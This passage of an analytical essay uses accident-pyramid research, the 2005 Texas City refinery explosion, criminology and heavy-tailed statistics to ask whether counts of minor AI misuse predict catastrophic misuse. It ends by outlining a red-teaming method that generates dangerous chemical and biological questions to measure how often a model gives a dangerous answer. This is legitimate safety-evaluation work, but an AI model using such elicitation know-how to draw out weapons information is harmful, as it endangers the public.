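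Andrew Hale, a safety researcher based in the Netherlands, reached a similar position. *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents* (Hale, 2002) attributes the general belief in shared causes to "careless reasoning" and warns that it can seriously misdirect safety work. Wright describes Hale's alternative, a separate pyramid for each type of event. Each pyramid starts with a particular deviation from normal, such as a valve left open, and rises through loss of control to the damage that deviation can cause. At a Dutch chemical plant, Hale found that almost all the injuries that led to lost working time happened during activities such as walking around the site or using the stairs. The worst accident in that pyramid would be a fatal fall rather than an explosion. *Seveso Accident Analysis and Safety Management System* (Vallerotonda, Pirone and colleagues, 2016) summarizes a 2015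 study by Linda Bellamy, which likewise found that small accidents help prevent major ones only when both involve the same type of hazard.

If that is right, safety managers need to know which minor injuries belong to a pyramid with a death at the top. For *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, published by the American Society of Safety Professionals, researchers studied 1,028 cases from seven multinational companies with about a million workers in total. They judged whether each event could "reasonably and realistically" have killed somebody or caused a life-threatening or life-altering injury if it happened again. For example, a foot broken by stepping on a rock in the car park and a foot broken by a forklift are the same injury in the company's records, but only the second accident could easily have killed the worker.

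On average, 21% of reported cases could have caused a serious injury or death. The share that could have been fatal must be lower, since the definition includes serious injuries that people survive. The 21% average also hides a range of 10% to 36% between companies, so a firm can't assume the average applies to it. A company with 100 injuries, 36 of them potentially serious, has more to worry about than one with 200 injuries, 20 of them potentially serious.

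The researchers then compared the causes of 55 events with potential for serious harm and 35 without it. Failures in life-saving rules, such as those for cutting the power to a machine before repairing it, accounted for 42% of the events with serious potential and none of the others. Other human factors accounted for 11% of the events with serious potential and 74% of the others. Of 126 injuries connected with work such as operating mobile equipment or working at height, 114 had potential for serious harm.

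Some of this contrast follows from the definitions. Companies write life-saving rules for hazards that can kill, so a sprained back will seldom involve a breach of one. And if researchers rate a case as potentially fatal because it involved a fall from a height, they will find that working at height is associated with potentially fatal cases. The researchers' statistical model classified 78% of events correctly, but guessing "serious" every time would have been right 70% of the time, because 319 of the 457 cases in that analysis had serious potential. There is good evidence that minor injuries involve different hazards from serious ones, but it is much less clear that the managers, training and work pressures behind them differ.

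The useful idea in this research is the serious-injury precursor, which ASSP defines as a high-risk situation without effective controls that will seriously injure or kill someone if it continues. In its example, a worker on a scaffold 30 feet up ties his safety line to a cable tray, trips, and falls when the tray gives way. Crews at the site had routinely improvised anchor points, and nobody had inspected the scaffold. An observer could have discovered both problems before the fall. The researchers estimated that interviews or observation would have revealed the precursors in 87% of the 55 cases with serious potential.

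However, it is hard to judge how harmful an incident could have been. ASSP's researchers agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but staff on the British railways rated a third of the incidents they reported as potentially fatal. Wright suspected that some wanted the railway to take them seriously and that others imagined every possible failure happening at once. The people running the reporting system tried their own rating scale, but it proved unreliable.

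### When someone intends the harm

The severity of an accident depends largely on luck, but a person who deliberately misuses AI chooses the target and the scale. Frauds are often small because the fraudster wants money without a police investigation. In a railway near miss, a safeguard fails but, by chance, no harm results. Most petty frauds succeed as intended, so they don't suggest that something larger almost happened.

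Chance still matters in some deliberate crimes. Franklin Zimring (1968), in *Is Gun Control Likely to Reduce Violent Killings?*, compared gun and knife attacks in Chicago and found that the gun attacks were about five times as likely to kill. He argued that many killers had not set out with a fixed intention to kill. The accident model works reasonably well for such assaults, with the weapon as the source of energy. Nonfatal and fatal shootings have similar causes, so a city that prevents shootings should expect fewer deaths. The model fits because the attackers were doing much the same thing whether or not the victim died, so it doesn't extend to someone trying to steal a password.

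People who intend harm can also change their method when something blocks them, so stopping minor misuse may not prevent major misuse. The evidence differs by type of offender. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the observations, but in 27% the benefits spread beyond the protected area or target. Many offenders evidently don't look for another opportunity when an easy one is gone. Terrorists seem to be more persistent. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. A ban may therefore discourage a casual scammer but only inconvenience someone determined to kill.

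Concealment distorts the count in the other direction. Workers may hide minor injuries after they happen, but they don't avoid them to keep a planned explosion secret. Someone planning a mass-casualty attack, however, has good reason to avoid minor misuse, such as writing a phishing email, that could get their account banned. The most careful attackers may therefore add nothing to the statistics on minor misuse, while careless ones add a lot.

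### Whether offenders specialise or escalate

The closest evidence on whether the same people cause minor and major deliberate harms comes from criminology, where researchers have followed thousands of people through police and court records. If offenders escalate from minor to serious crimes, a rise in shoplifting could be an early sign of more robbery, but if they specialise, it is little evidence about robbery.

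Most research on ordinary crime finds that offenders are versatile. *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (Wolfgang, Figlio and Sellin, 1972) traced 9,945 boys born in 1945 who grew up in Philadelphia. The 6% with five or more police contacts committed just over half of the cohort's offences and 71% of its homicides. The type of a boy's last offence did little to predict the type of his next. *Specialization in Juvenile Court Careers* (Farrington, Snyder and Finnegan, 1988) examined nearly 70,000 juvenile court records and found a small amount of specialisation and a great deal of versatility.

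Violence follows a pattern similar to the accident pyramid. Alex Piquero (2000), in *Frequency, Specialization, and Violence in Offending Careers*, found little sign of specialists in violence, but people who offended more often were more likely to have a violent offence among their crimes. Repetition alone can produce this pattern, without any escalation. If each offence has a 10% chance of being violent, someone with two offences has a 19% chance of at least one violent crime, and someone with ten has a 65% chance.

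Evidence for escalation is mixed. *A Longitudinal Study of Escalation in Crime Seriousness* (Liu, Francis and Soothill, 2011) followed offenders born in 1953 in England and Wales. Their crimes tended to become more serious with each further conviction, but this was partly offset by a decline in seriousness with age. Adults also specialise more than juveniles. *Specialization and Seriousness During Adult Criminal Careers* (Blumstein and colleagues, 1988) found that fraud and drug offenders were among the most likely to be rearrested for the same type of crime. Fraud is a large part of minor AI misuse, so this is a reason to expect less movement from minor to major misuse than the findings on the Philadelphia boys would suggest.

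These findings come from crimes that need little preparation. A burglar who meets the homeowner can become violent immediately, with no new skill or equipment. Building a weapon that could kill thousands takes knowledge, materials and usually months of work, and very few people, even among criminals, want to do it. Mass killers are so rare that a cohort of ten thousand will usually contain none, so no study of this kind can measure how often petty offenders become mass killers. Criminology gives good grounds for expecting a person who uses AI for one petty crime to use it for others, but little reason to expect that person to attempt mass murder.

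### Four questions to ask about minor and major misuse

The accident research and criminology suggest four questions to ask about any minor misuse and the major misuse it supposedly foreshadows. Stealing a car for a joyride and driving a car into a crowd make a simple test case.

1. Do the same people do both? If they do, stopping petty offenders also stops some future attackers. Joyriders are mostly young people looking for excitement, and hardly any go on to attack a crowd.
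2. Do they have the same motive? A youth club might reduce joyriding by giving bored teenagers something else to do in the evening. It would have no effect on somebody who wants to kill strangers.
3. Do both need the same skills and materials? Here the answer is yes, since both need a car and the ability to drive. But millions of law-abiding people have those too, so a rise in joyriding is poor evidence that more people have become capable of an attack.
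4. Do the same barriers stop both? An immobiliser stops a joyrider, and it may stop an attacker who has to steal a car, but not one who rents. Bollards protect the crowd and do nothing about joyriding. If thieves discover a way around the immobiliser, an attacker can use it as well, even though he has nothing else in common with them.

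## The Texas City refinery, where the injury rate missed the danger

Hale argued in 2002 that each kind of hazard needs its own pyramid. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 people at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, where managers had been reporting their lowest injury rate on record. Engineers distinguish process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, from personal safety, which covers falls, cuts and other everyday injuries. Managers at Texas City measured personal safety and assumed that process safety was improving with it.

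### The explosion

On the morning of 23 March 2005, operators restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the start-up procedure. The level gauge covered only about the bottom ten feet of the tower. Shortly after 1 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet when the true level was 158 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded.

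The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top, and three relief valves opened to protect the tower from the pressure. They sent the liquid to a drum with a tall stack open to the air, a 1950s design without a flare to burn off escaping gas. The drum overfilled, and liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The 15 people who died were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, the nearest of them 121 feet from the drum. Another 180 people were injured, and the losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

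### Two sets of numbers

In July 2004 the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining that the site had its "best ever" recordable injury rate. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might also be the best ever.

The danger was visible in other figures. Loss-of-containment incidents, in which hazardous material escapes from a pipe or vessel, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. By August 2004, process accidents had cost the site $136 million that year, more than 90% of the total for all BP's refineries.

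The 90% share is less striking than it sounds, because a single fire can dominate one year's losses. Texas City's share over five years was 45%, and it was one of the largest refineries in the country. The rise in leaks is harder to dismiss. If leaks occur independently, a yearly count of 400 would typically vary by about 20 through chance, and this one rose by 208. More operating time is unlikely to explain the rise, since breakdowns and repairs kept the plant's equipment out of use more in 2004 than in 2002. Better reporting could explain part of it, although the CSB found that staff often failed to report serious events.

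### How the injury rate could improve while the danger grew

In an ordinary year, most recordable injuries at a refinery are falls, cuts and strains. The risk of an explosion doesn't affect the count until one happens. Suppose a refinery has 2,000 workers, 20 recordable injuries a year and a 1% yearly chance of a major explosion. Its managers run a campaign about gloves and handrails, which cuts injuries to 15 a year, but they let the alarms and valves deteriorate, which raises the yearly chance of an explosion to 5%. In the 19 years out of 20 without an explosion, the injury rate is 0.75 per 100 workers, down from 1.0, even though the expected number of deaths from explosions has risen fivefold.

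Ordinary injuries and explosions also have different safeguards. Gloves, handrails and careful habits prevent ordinary injuries, while gauges, alarms, relief valves and flares prevent explosions. In 2001 the site's managers blamed 90% of its injuries on unsafe acts, close to the 88% that Heinrich had given 70 years earlier, and asked more workers to join a programme for correcting unsafe behaviour. The programme produced 48,000 observations in 2004, but it did not usually examine safety systems or management. Managers already knew before the fatal start-up that the tower's level gauge, its sight glass (a window for checking the level by eye) and a pressure valve were faulty, so more observations of workers' behaviour would not have got them repaired.

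Barriers against explosions are also expensive. Capital spending at the refinery fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and maintenance spending fell by 41% during the 1990s. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but a large part of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. A safety campaign can improve the injury rate within months, but a neglected pipe may take years to burst. Consultants who interviewed staff reported that managers found it more acceptable to save money on equipment because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch".

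Bonuses reinforced this. In 2003 and 2004 the refinery's bonus formula weighted cost at 50% and safety at 10%, and its only safety measure was the injury rate. The refinery also tracked the share of process safety tasks, such as repairs recommended by an audit, that staff completed on time. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The site's process safety manager said it had been falling since 2003, when the company dropped the measure from the bonus formula. Pressure to report few injuries may also have distorted the injury rate. The site's 2005 safety plan listed as a major risk that staff were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences".

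The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, also relied on injury rates. It focused its inspections on sites where they were high, and CSB concluded that this drew attention away from rarer, catastrophic accidents. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations at Texas City and fined BP $21 million, its largest fine up to then.

### Warnings from staff and from earlier releases

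Many people at the refinery saw the danger. In 2002 a new director judged its equipment to be "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study warned of a major accident, citing more than 80 releases of flammable hydrocarbons in two years. It recommended $235 million of extra maintenance, mostly for storage tanks, docks and utilities. It also called for a further study of the process units, one of which contained the tower that later overflowed, but BP never carried out that study.

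In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. In February 2005 the site's safety manager wrote that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening". On 15 March, eight days before the explosion, the 2005 plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

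Managers did respond to the warnings, mainly by enforcing work rules more strictly. BP's senior executives considered intervening further, but a BP vice-president said they held back because the injury rate had improved. This is the clearest evidence that the injury rate was harmful as well as uninformative. BP had reason to distrust it. In 2004 three of its engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published the lessons of a series of accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland and warned that days off work are a poor measure of process safety.

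The most specific warnings were earlier accidents involving the same equipment. The stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents. BP and Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, investigated only two as safety incidents, and three did not appear in any company database. In May 1995, someone left a valve open for more than 20 hours during a start-up of the same tower, and vapour escaped from the stack. In 2004, at the neighbouring unit, relief valves stuck open, another drum filled, its high-level switch failed, and liquid overflowed from the top of its stack. Crews sprayed water on the 840 gallons that escaped, and nothing ignited. BP's investigators blamed operator error and the faulty switch, but did not discuss whether the drum was too small or its stack should have been open to the air.

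The tower had a similar history. In 15 of the previous 19 start-ups, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge, and in eight of them it stayed there for more than an hour.

A count of such start-ups would have been a hazard-specific indicator, which is a count of small events that can develop into one particular kind of disaster. A harmless overfill of a tower begins with the same steps as an explosion, until a barrier holds or the vapour does not ignite. A twisted ankle involves none of those steps. Managers could have learned from the count that a barrier was failing in about four start-ups out of five, but not when the explosion would happen. The liquid did not rise as high in any of those start-ups as it did on 23 March.

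### What the Baker panel found

At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel of eleven people, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, to review safety at its five American refineries. In *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". They found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries and noted that other companies also judged process safety by injury rates.

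BP also tracked several measures of process safety, but it apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. A better indicator would have helped only if someone senior had been prepared to act on it. The CSB concluded that cost-cutting had impaired process safety at Texas City, but Baker and colleagues did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money for safety.

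Texas City is only one refinery, but *Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) covered 1,086 American sites that stored dangerous chemicals. Co-author Isadore Rosenthal also sat on the Baker panel. The study compared each site's rate of injuries and work-related illnesses from 1996 to 2000 with whether it had reported a major chemical accident in those years. Among the sites compared, 53 had an accident that killed someone, damaged the environment, forced people to evacuate or shelter indoors, or did at least $100,000 of damage. Those sites averaged 2.62 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers a year, lower than the average of 3.46 at the rest.

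The main reason is that sites do different work. Poultry plants, for example, have many injuries but few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and far more chemicals that can explode. After adjusting for the amount and type of dangerous chemicals at each site, Elliott and colleagues found no statistically significant link between injury rates and chemical accidents in either direction. Sites with more than ten injuries per 100 workers a year may have had more chemical accidents that hurt people, but chance could explain that result. The study covered so few accidents that it could have missed a modest link, but it gives the manager of a plant with a low injury rate no reason to worry less about explosions.

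### A pyramid of process accidents

The CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union jointly write a standard for measuring process safety. API published it in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. The standard keeps the shape of the accident pyramid but counts only process safety events, so it excludes a fall on the stairs. Keim, who testified for API at a CSB hearing in 2012, said that excellent personal safety figures are "no indication" of process safety.

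The pyramid has four tiers. The table applies them to events at Texas City, which happened before the standard existed.

| Tier | What it counts | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences, judged by harm to people, cost and the amount released | The explosion of March 2005 |
| 2 | Releases with less serious consequences | Possibly the 840-gallon spill in 2004 |
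| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Liquid rising above the range of the tower's gauge |
| 4 | Failures of operating discipline and management | Staff ticking off start-up steps that nobody had carried out |

According to API's summary of the current (2021) edition of *Recommended Practice 754*, Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for nationwide public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for use within each plant.

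According to the standard's introduction, reproduced in the engineering standards catalogue GlobalSpec, major accidents seldom have a single cause and usually result from several failures that coincide. This is the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which every barrier has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Gomez (2012), in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*, illustrates it with corrosion. A company designs and carries out its equipment audits badly, makes repairs late and ignores visible signs of corrosion, and finally a pipe leaks. The standard's lower tiers count weaknesses like these, and its upper tiers count the accidents that result when they coincide.

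### Whether the lower tiers predict the upper ones

Many users of the standard assume that minor events warn of serious ones. AIChE (2016), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says that if low-consequence events become more frequent, a more serious one may be imminent. It promises that a good set of indicators will "serve as your crystal ball". The argument is plausible, but the article presents it as part of the method, not as a test result.

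Testing it is difficult because the top tier contains so few events. Gomez, who was the CSB's director of recommendations, reported a statistician's estimate that a refinery with 2,000 workers would have one or two Tier 1 events a year. Roughly 80% of American refineries have fewer than 1,000 employees. With so few events, many sites could reliably detect only a change at least as large as a doubling, and even a doubling is easy to miss in a single year. Suppose a plant that averages one Tier 1 event a year treats three or more as an alarm. Luck alone will set off the alarm in about 8% of years. If the plant's true average doubles to two, the alarm will still go off in only about a third of years.

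Tiers 3 and 4 have many more events but no standard definitions, so each plant decides what to count. Researchers therefore can't easily pool data across plants to test whether those with more Tier 3 events later have more Tier 1 events. A plant will record more events when it starts looking harder for them, as the mines did after a death. Gomez also criticised the upper tiers for leaving out releases in which the controls "functioned as designed". That rule might have excluded some of the earlier releases from the Texas City stack, because the relief valves opened as they should.

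In 2012, Gomez called for data to test how well the different indicators predict. Ten years later, CSB closed its recommendation to API. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) assessed whether the standard contained the right types of indicator and found that the drafting committee was not diverse enough, but it did not assess whether the indicators predict anything. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) lists the standard among the industry's improvements, also without evidence that a bad year in the lower tiers tends to come before a serious release.

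A Dutch study that traced accidents backwards offers partial support. Kooi, Bellamy and Manuel (2019), in *Presenting RIVM's Publically Available Database of Dutch Major Hazard Chemical Accidents*, broke 322 accidents into sequences of failed barriers. The most common initial failure, in 68 accidents, was in the safety checks before start-up. In 158 accidents, nearly half, equipment meant to indicate abnormal conditions was missing or did not work. Both failures occurred at Texas City, so a plant that counts them is at least counting failures that recur in the lead-up to chemical accidents.

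However, the database contains only accidents. If plants skip start-up checks every week without consequence, a skipped check is a weak sign that an accident is coming, even though it appears in a fifth of accidents. Kooi and colleagues suggest adding near misses to the database, which would show how often plants recover from the same failures.

### The three deaths in 2004

Someone who trusts the older pyramid could reply that injuries did give a warning, because three workers died at Texas City in the year before the explosion. In May 2004 a contractor fell to his death inside a tower. In September hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally, when they opened a pipe they believed was safely isolated. Earlier, in March, a furnace pipe had also burst, starting a fire that caused $30 million of damage.

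This is partly right, because CSB classed both the steam accident and the furnace fire as process safety accidents, and two of those in six months should have alarmed BP more than they did. But they were severe events involving a related hazard, which API's upper tiers would now record, so they don't show that minor injuries were a good guide to the danger. The injury rate also concealed the deaths, because BP counted each death as one injury, the same as a cut that needed stitches.

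The number of deaths alone is a weaker signal than it seems. The site had 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion, an average of 0.77 a year. At a constant rate, three or more deaths would occur in a single year about once every 25 years by chance. Even if nothing had got worse, the prediction that someone would die at the refinery within 12 to 18 months was more likely than not to come true. The reasons for the prediction were more informative. The plan listed failing equipment, poor inspection of safety-critical instruments and gaps in operators' competence, all of which contributed to the explosion.

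Hindsight makes all of these warnings look clearer. Investigators who start from an explosion will usually find earlier leaks and worried staff, and the CSB did not compare Texas City with refineries that had both but never exploded. The case is therefore strong evidence that personal injuries are the wrong small events to count, but it does not show whether leaks and overfilled towers are good predictors.

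The earlier releases could have been useful even if they predicted nothing, because each one exposed a fault that BP could have fixed. In March 2004, relief valves released a vapour cloud from the stack, including about 4,000 pounds of hexane. BP calculated that a flare would have cut the total emissions to under 150 pounds. In 2002, BP's engineers had proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

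An AI company's count of banned spammers and scammers resembles the injury rate at Texas City. The count can fall because the company has built a better spam filter, even as the safeguards that stop the same model from helping with a weapon get worse, since those depend on different tests, staff and budgets. If executives or regulators reward a low scam count, the company will probably direct money and attention toward lowering it. A hazard-specific indicator would instead count failures that could lead to one kind of catastrophic misuse, such as each time a safeguard against weapons help let a dangerous answer through, whether or not anyone used it. Which failures to count will differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they may be harder to count than pipe leaks because attackers may try to hide them.

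## Whether the rate of rare events can be calculated from frequent ones

Managers at Texas City could not have used the number of overfilled towers to calculate how many years to expect before an explosion, but seismologists can make this kind of estimate for earthquakes. Earthquake sizes follow a regular pattern, so seismologists can count the common small tremors and estimate the rate of earthquakes larger than any a region has recorded. Researchers have tried similar calculations for terrorist attacks, cyber losses and the outputs of AI models. The results depend heavily on how far the calculation reaches beyond the data and on whether the large events follow the same pattern as the small ones.

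### The tail formula

Many kinds of harm have a heavy tail, which means that very large events, though rare, account for much of the total. Human height has no such tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but one warehouse fire can easily cost more than a thousand kitchen fires. The simplest model of a heavy tail is a power law, in which the number of events falls by the same factor each time the size grows tenfold. If *N* events are larger than some size *x*₀, the number expected to exceed a larger size *x* is

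*N* × (*x* / *x*₀)^(−*α*)

The exponent *α* (alpha) determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If *α* is 1, events ten times as large are a tenth as common, and if it is 2, they are a hundredth as common.

Suppose criminals use AI in 100,000 frauds a year that each cost more than $10,000, and a government wants to know how many will cost more than $1 billion, a threshold 100,000 times as high.

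| Value of *α* | Expected frauds above $1 billion a year |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.003 |

Moving *α* from 1 to 1.5 changes the forecast rate about 300-fold, from one such fraud a year to one in three centuries. In general, an error of *d* in the exponent changes the forecast by a factor of (*x* / *x*₀)^*d*, which grows as *x* gets further from *x*₀. At 100 times the starting size, the same error of 0.5 would change the forecast only tenfold.

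With 100,000 frauds on file, the usual estimate of *α* has a standard error of *α* / √*N*, or about 0.003. But if *α* is 1, then 90,000 of those frauds cost less than $100,000, so the estimate mostly describes how quickly small frauds become rarer as their size increases. The pattern could easily change for larger frauds, where banks check payments by hand. The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. It can look like a power law over a long stretch of the data and then fall much faster.

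### Terrorist attacks

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated how likely an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 had been, using only the sizes of other attacks. From a database of 13,274 terrorist attacks that killed at least one person between 1968 and 2007, they removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people, and fitted curves to the rest. The deadliest remaining attack, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people, so they had to extrapolate to an attack about five and a half times as deadly as any in the remaining data.

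For attacks that killed at least ten people, a power law with *α* of about 1.4 fitted well. (Clauset and Woodard give 2.4 because they use the exponent of the probability density, which is higher by one.) In the last ten years of the data, 8.3% of attacks killed ten or more people. If that share held across the whole database, there were about 1,100 such attacks. The expected number with at least 2,749 deaths is 1,100 × (2,749 / 10)^(−1.4), or about 0.42, so the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−0.42), or 34%, which is roughly Clauset and Woodard's answer. They also refitted their curves to thousands of random resamplings of the data to see how much chance could change the estimate.

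| Curve fitted | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point chosen afresh each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential (falls faster than a power law) | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

Statistical tests could not determine which curve was right. Clauset and Woodard put the chance of an attack that large at 11 to 35% and concluded that its size was not a statistical outlier. Their estimate rose to 56% when they fitted a separate curve for each type of weapon, so the true uncertainty is wider than that range.

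Their data also contain good evidence for a stable ratio in deliberate harm. Between 1999 and 2006 the yearly number of deadly attacks rose about twentyfold, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%. No ratio in the mining data was as steady. However, the step from attacks that kill at least one person to attacks that kill at least ten is much smaller than the step from ordinary crime to mass killing.

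If the ratio also holds for larger attacks, the forecast depends on how many attacks there are. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 4–12% chance of another attack on the scale of September 11, 2001 if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000. Reducing terrorism in general would therefore reduce the chance of a very large attack. That conclusion follows from their assumption that one unchanging process produces attacks of every size, so it isn't evidence for the assumption. A decade without such an attack would also do little to test the middle forecast, because it would be unsurprising whether the chance was 19% or 46%.

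The journal published several responses. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) reports that the discussants questioned whether attacks are independent of each other and come from a single distribution. Clauset and Woodard agree that the assumption can't hold strictly, since technology and politics change, but think it is reasonable for attacks worldwide over decades.

Extrapolating is much less reasonable for attacks that could kill a million people. The fitted power law gives about 0.0001 such attacks in 40 years. Fitting only the international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, gives an *α* of about 0.93 and roughly 30 times as many. Neither estimate deserves much trust, because a person with a bomb or a rifle cannot kill a million people. The same power law would have to hold for a different kind of weapon, and chemical and biological attacks were rare at every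 size in the record.

### Data breaches and cyber losses

Computer crime has heavier-tailed losses than terrorism. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted the personal identities lost in each data breach and found an *α* of 0.7 ± 0.1 across organisations of different types and sizes. When *α* is 1 or less, the average never stabilises, because an event large enough to raise it again eventually occurs. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found tails of this kind in financial losses from cyber events between 2008 and 2020.

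A power law like this can't continue forever, since hackers can't steal more records than exist. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) examined hacking breaches since 2014 and found that a lognormal curve fitted the largest ones as well as a power law with an upper limit. It put the limit at tens of billions of records. Breaches of more than a billion had already happened, so extending a pure power law much further would predict impossible breaches.

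Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used smaller events to estimate how often to expect a cyber catastrophe. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for those caused by events with several victims. They found more than 150 such events, four of which cost at least $1 billion. Insurance payouts don't show the full economic loss, so they ranked events by the number of organisations that made a claim, adjusted for the number of claims in the dataset from each year. They estimated *α* at about 0.74, which makes events ten times as large about 5.5 times as rare.

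The largest event was the mass theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Henderson and colleagues expect an event of that size about every 4 years, one ten times as large every 28 years, and one 100 times as large, with losses of up to $200 billion, every 206 years. The standard deviation of the 206-year figure is 621 years, so it could be wrong by a very large factor. Their figure for an event 1,000 times as large, 906 years, looks like a mistake. When the wait is averaged over many fitted power laws, each tenfold increase in size should multiply it by at least as much as the previous increase did, but it grows more than sevenfold from 28 to 206 years and less than fivefold from 206 to 906.

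The 28-year figure implies about one event since 1998 that cost at least ten times as much as MOVEit, but a catalogue of cyber catastrophes lists nine. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses in the catalogue date from 1998 to 2004, and that only one event since 2005 would qualify if the loss threshold were slightly higher. They may be right, but then the rate of very large events fell sharply between the two periods, and the method assumes a constant rate.

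They also assume that small and large events follow one distribution. Their main evidence is that the four billion-dollar events all rank among the ten with the most victims. A lognormal curve fit the data at least as well as the power law, which they chose partly because they wanted a worst case. One of the four events, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, came from a faulty software update, so the slope partly reflects how many companies depend on the same software and is weaker evidence of what criminals are trying to do.

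### When the largest events have a separate source

Suppose a city wants to know the chance that fire will destroy 10,000 homes in one night. It has excellent records of kitchen fires, including a few that spread along a whole street, and it could fit a power law to them. But wartime bombing could also cause such a fire, and the chance of bombing doesn't depend on the number of kitchen fires.

Statistically, the bombing belongs to a second process with its own rate, *r*. The expected number of large events is then

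*N* × (*x* / *x*₀)^(−*α*) + *r*

In the fraud example with an *α* of 1.5, the first term is 0.003 a year. Suppose that a few well-funded groups could also use AI for billion-dollar sabotage, and together do so once in 50 years, so *r* is 0.02. The total is then about 0.023 a year. Doubling the number of ordinary frauds would raise it by only about 14%, and stopping all of them would still leave 0.02. Data on another million frauds would make the estimate of *α* more precise but would not help estimate *r*.

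A second process can be visible in the data if the largest event lies far above the line through the others. Clauset and Woodard found that the 2001 attack was not such an outlier, and suggested that the processes behind large attacks may not differ fundamentally from those behind small ones. This is weak evidence for a single process. An attack with an 11–35% chance under one process isn't surprising, but a separate kind of group, with its own rate of attacks and unusual ambitions, could have produced the same record.

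When the numbers aren't enough to settle the question, it is better to ask whether minor and major misuse involve the same people, motives, skills and barriers. With AI, *r* can also change abruptly. If no model can help with a certain kind of attack this year but one released next year can, the rate of AI-assisted attacks of that kind may jump from zero while the number of scams stays the same.

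### What years without a catastrophe show

Even if a kind of event has never happened, the record gives an upper limit on its rate. With a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of no events in *n* years is *e*^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n* a year.

Suppose four years pass without a mass-casualty attack in which AI played a part. The 95% upper limit on the rate is then about 3/4, or 0.75 attacks a year, so an average of one attack every 16 months is still consistent with the record. The record is strong evidence against a rate of two a year, which would give only a 0.03% chance of four years without an attack. But rates of 0.1 and 0.0001 a year would both fit it comfortably. Lowering the limit to 1% a year would take about 300 years without an attack.

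The rule also assumes a constant rate. If models became capable of real help only in the fourth year, only one year without an attack is relevant, and the limit is three attacks a year. Dividing by the number of users doesn't lower this limit. With a billion users, it becomes three attacks per billion users a year, which is still three attacks a year. The calculation also doesn't use the number of scams committed during the years without an attack.

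### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

Unlike insurers and police, AI developers can run a model many thousands of times before release and measure how close each attempt comes to a dangerous answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used such measurements in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures too rare to show up in an ordinary test.

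1. They had a model without safety training write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, each meant to draw out a particular piece of information.
2. For each question they measured the elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the tested model gives the dangerous answer. A question that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 has a *p* of 0.0001, though a single try would almost certainly record it as safe. In most experiments they calculated *p* directly, from the probability that the model assigned to one fixed sentence.
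3. They converted each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls in a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a test of 100 to 1,000 questions.
4. They extended the line to estimate the worst question among tens of thousands.

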